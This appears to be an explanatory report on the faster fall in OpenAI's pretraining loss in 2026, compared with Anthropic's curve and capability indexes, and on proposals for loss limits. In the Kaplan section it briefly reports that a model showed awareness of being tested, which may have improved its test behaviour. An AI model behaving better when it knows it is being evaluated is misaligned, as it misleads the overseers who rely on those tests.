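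The best explanation for the 2024 break is therefore a new use of compute that started from a low base and worked mainly on checkable problems. The timing doesn't match exactly, since Epoch AI's index began rising faster five months before o1-preview came out. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer inference and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The continued fast pace in 2026 is harder to attribute to a low base, and by then pretraining loss was also falling faster at OpenAI.

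## The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. AI companies had mostly kept such figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that progress in training models to predict text is key to understanding advances in AI. He also proposed that companies agree on loss limits and cross each one only once they can monitor their models well enough.

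OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The scores are for base models, before any reinforcement learning, and writing out intermediate steps doesn't improve them. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with chart values from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

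| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Pretraining loss hardly changed for nearly three years after GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

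METR fitted two straight lines to the data, joined at a break in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model, which is sensible because companies usually release a model some time after training it. Plotting an unreleased model beside released ones therefore makes the latest progress look faster.

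The ratio of seven is sensitive to the choice of earlier trend, as the ratio for speech recognition was. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted. Drawing a line from GPT-3.5 to o3 gives an earlier pace of 0.036 a year and a ratio of about four. Starting at GPT-4 instead gives a ratio of about 40, although rounding in GPT-4's score makes that figure very uncertain.

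### Why the fall should have slowed

Under a fixed power law, loss should fall by less each year even if compute grows exponentially. Suppose effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more calculation, grows by a factor g every year. If E is the floor that no amount of compute can remove, the loss after t years is

L(t) = E + R₀·g^(−αt),

where R₀ is the starting loss above the floor and α is the scaling exponent. The part above the floor shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the yearly drop shrinks by that fraction too. With fivefold growth and an exponent of 0.178, the figure from Hoffmann's corrected formula, the fraction is a quarter. A model that starts 0.20 above the floor would improve by 0.050 in the first year, 0.037 in the second and 0.028 in the third.

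The speed of the fall at any moment is

α · ln g · (L − E).

Because the last factor was smaller by 2026 than before, ln g had to rise at least sevenfold for loss to fall seven times as fast with the same exponent. The new growth factor therefore had to be at least the seventh power of the old one. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to grow 78,000-fold a year, which is absurd as a steady rate. If it had been growing 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be 17-fold. At the bottom of METR's range, a fourfold speed-up, growth would only have had to rise from 1.5-fold to about fivefold a year, the usual rate for leading language models.

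So the break is either astonishing or fairly ordinary, depending on how fast OpenAI's effective compute grew before 2026. OpenAI hasn't disclosed that.

### Catching up after a stall

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the period before the break was the unusual one. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once it fixed its pretraining problems, it could use the accumulated research and spare compute together.

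The timing fits, since OpenAI's model code-named Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to train again at a larger scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In its product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI similarly describes the model as the product of years of research and large bets on pretraining, although companies are likely to describe their products that way.

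Some evidence also suggests that more hardware was due in 2026. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that AI companies would complete their first one-gigawatt computing sites that year, including the one in Abilene that OpenAI uses. But a site's capacity doesn't show how much of it went to pretraining.

GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt that compute alone explains the faster fall in loss. Its pretraining run was much larger than GPT-4o's, but its loss was only 0.028 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was another 0.115 lower, a gain about four times as large. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4o, for example, repeating its gain four times would take at least 10,000 times more compute, and nobody's computing capacity grew that much in under two years. Better methods or data must have contributed a lot, unless GPT-4.5's run went badly and got much less out of its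 compute than it should have. gw's account allows for that, since it assumes OpenAI had pretraining problems to fix.

Catching up should end at some point. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, loss would reach 0.70 by about February 2027 at the 2026 pace, or in spring 2028 at the earlier pace. If models pass 0.70 early in 2027 and keep improving at the same speed, gw's catch-up explanation will look weaker. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

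### AI help with research

AI may also have sped up the research itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) concluded that, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is accurate, AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. Even if the twofold speed-up reported for Anthropic also applied at OpenAI, it would explain only a small part of a sevenfold change.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Pachocki says that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research program. The slope of capability scores also changed in 2024, and nostalgebraist points out that nobody attributed that change to help from AI agents. Agents weren't good enough yet, so a company's progress can evidently change pace without them.

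AI help could still matter more from here on, because it would tend to keep the pace high or raise it further, whereas two years of stored-up research can be used only once.

### Code, tokens and the test set

Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artifact of measurement. One reason he gave is that the test consists of code, and recent models focus more on code in training. A model with more code in its training data will predict code better even if its predictions of other text haven't improved much. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the choice of how much code to include among the unglamorous sources of progress in pretraining, so Ord's objection is plausible.

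The best evidence against this objection comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured their loss on nine datasets, all newer than the models' training data, and grouped them into web text, code and miscellaneous material. Models that predicted one group well also predicted the others well, and the main result barely changed with the choice of group. OpenAI's test could still be a special case, because later training data may contain more code that resembles the company's own.

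A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies usually produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token is equivalent to 0.859 per old token, and GPT-4o would be a clear improvement over GPT-4 that the chart doesn't show. This correction would add about 0.015 a year to the pace over the three years before the break, reducing METR's ratio from seven to about four.

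It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for the change in tokenizer, but that change alone can't explain the break, because OpenAI introduced the new tokenizer in 2024 and loss fell fastest two years later. Researchers can compare models with different tokenizers by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, and Ivanov used a measure of this kind.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small, which makes each model's exact score less reliable. This affects comparisons between models less, because every model gets the same code and an unusually hard passage raises all the scores. Chance is unlikely to have produced a fall this large across several models in a row.

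### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data are a partial check, since they come from another company and another set of code. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published them on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The last column of this table gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

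| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
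| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company tests its models on its own code, so the much lower numbers for Claude models don't mean that they predict code better than OpenAI's. Only the trends within each table are comparable, and only roughly.

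The pretraining loss of Anthropic's released models fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which is barely a break from the earlier trend. Including unreleased models raises the 2026 pace to 0.043 a year, but that figure mixes release dates with the earlier dates at which unreleased models existed. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased model that nearly matched Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. If releases typically lag by three months, the 2026 pace drops to about 0.030 a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate.

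METR reached a similar conclusion in an update to its analysis. According to the Swedish outlet Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

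The total fall in loss since 2023 supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up. Between March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell 16% from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra and 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 was stronger than Claude 1 at the start and the two sets of code may have different loss floors. Still, even with its fast year, OpenAI did not improve more in total than Anthropic, which had kept a steadier pace.

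### Kaplan's case against relying on loss alone

Kaplan agrees that loss is a good research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them and scores 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

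A developer could also make its loss look worse without making its products worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly on a different objective. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Lowering a score on a capability index, by contrast, usually means selling a weaker model or lying about it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

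Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks might be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from a score of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which might have improved its behaviour in the tests.

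### No matching break in capability

Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's Capability Index sped up in early 2026 to match the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. This is puzzling if a better base model makes a better finished one. If capability depended only on loss, an abrupt change in the slope of one would appear in the other, whatever the scale.

In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested that capability also depends on how well a model uses many output tokens. A model scores higher on a benchmark if it can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes over thousands of tokens, and reinforcement learning can improve this ability without changing the loss. According to Techkoll, the researchers think the balance between this ability and the one measured by loss has varied among OpenAI's models.

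On this account, OpenAI's capability scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models made better use of their tokens, and in 2026 more because their underlying predictions improved. This fits the known scores, but it requires gains from token use to have slowed at about the time gains from prediction sped up. Nobody has published a separate measure of how well models use their tokens. METR also reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

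Ivanov's study estimates how much capability can improve without any fall in loss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index with

score = a + b · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c · (release date),

where a, b and c are constants. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c is the yearly gain at fixed loss, and it came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so improvement at fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress, with a range of 35% to 75%.

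Ivanov concludes that a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. Those companies may progress faster at constant loss than Ivanov estimates. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained about 15 points a year on the index, more than twice Ivanov's rate, while their loss hardly changed. That period includes the large gain from the introduction of reasoning models, which developers may not be able to repeat, whereas Ivanov compared only models that already reasoned. But a cap would also give companies a strong reason to put more effort into improvements that loss doesn't measure.

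It is also hard to infer particular abilities from a given loss. Pachocki notes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, which makes it hard to know what to expect at 0.70.

### Returns to compute when the compute is secret

The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows dates, but measuring returns to compute requires compute on that axis. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with the number of training operations. Without it, we can only estimate effective compute from the loss, and the estimate depends heavily on assumptions.

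The table below uses the exponent of 0.178 to estimate how much effective compute had to grow for loss to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. Since nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, it tries four values:

| Assumed floor | GPT-4's loss above the floor | Astra's loss above the floor | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.761 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.261 | 13 times |
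| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.161 | 40 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.061 | 1,000 times |

At fivefold growth a year, compute would have increased about 370 times over the same period, before counting any better methods. If the floor is 0.6 or less, OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-4 is smaller than this ordinary growth in compute would predict, and the slow years need more explanation than the fast one. If the floor is 0.7, the improvement is larger than compute alone would predict. Pachocki evidently expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably doesn't think the floor is as high as 0.7.

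The exponent is just as uncertain, because Hoffmann's team measured it on general text and OpenAI's test uses code. Halving the exponent squares every figure in the last column. A floor of 0.6 would then imply 1,600-fold growth, well above the comparison figure. So the same loss curve is consistent with returns that improved, worsened or stayed the same.

Pretraining had not reached a limit, since loss fell well below the level where it had stalled, and the unreleased model's loss was lower still. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 could easily have concluded that further pretraining would bring almost no improvement.

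Anthropic has disclosed slightly more about compute. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. This includes models that advanced the frontier, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Kaplan attributes their performance to rapid progress in algorithms and considers total training compute a worse guide to capability than loss. But an upper limit doesn't show how fast compute grew, since a company could have increased its compute ninefold, from 10²⁵ operations to 9×10²⁵, and stayed below the limit.

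Even a full list of training runs would leave out much of the compute behind these models. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. When an experiment leads to a better training method, the next model's loss falls without a larger training run. Counting only the final run would credit the whole improvement to the method, although finding it took compute too.
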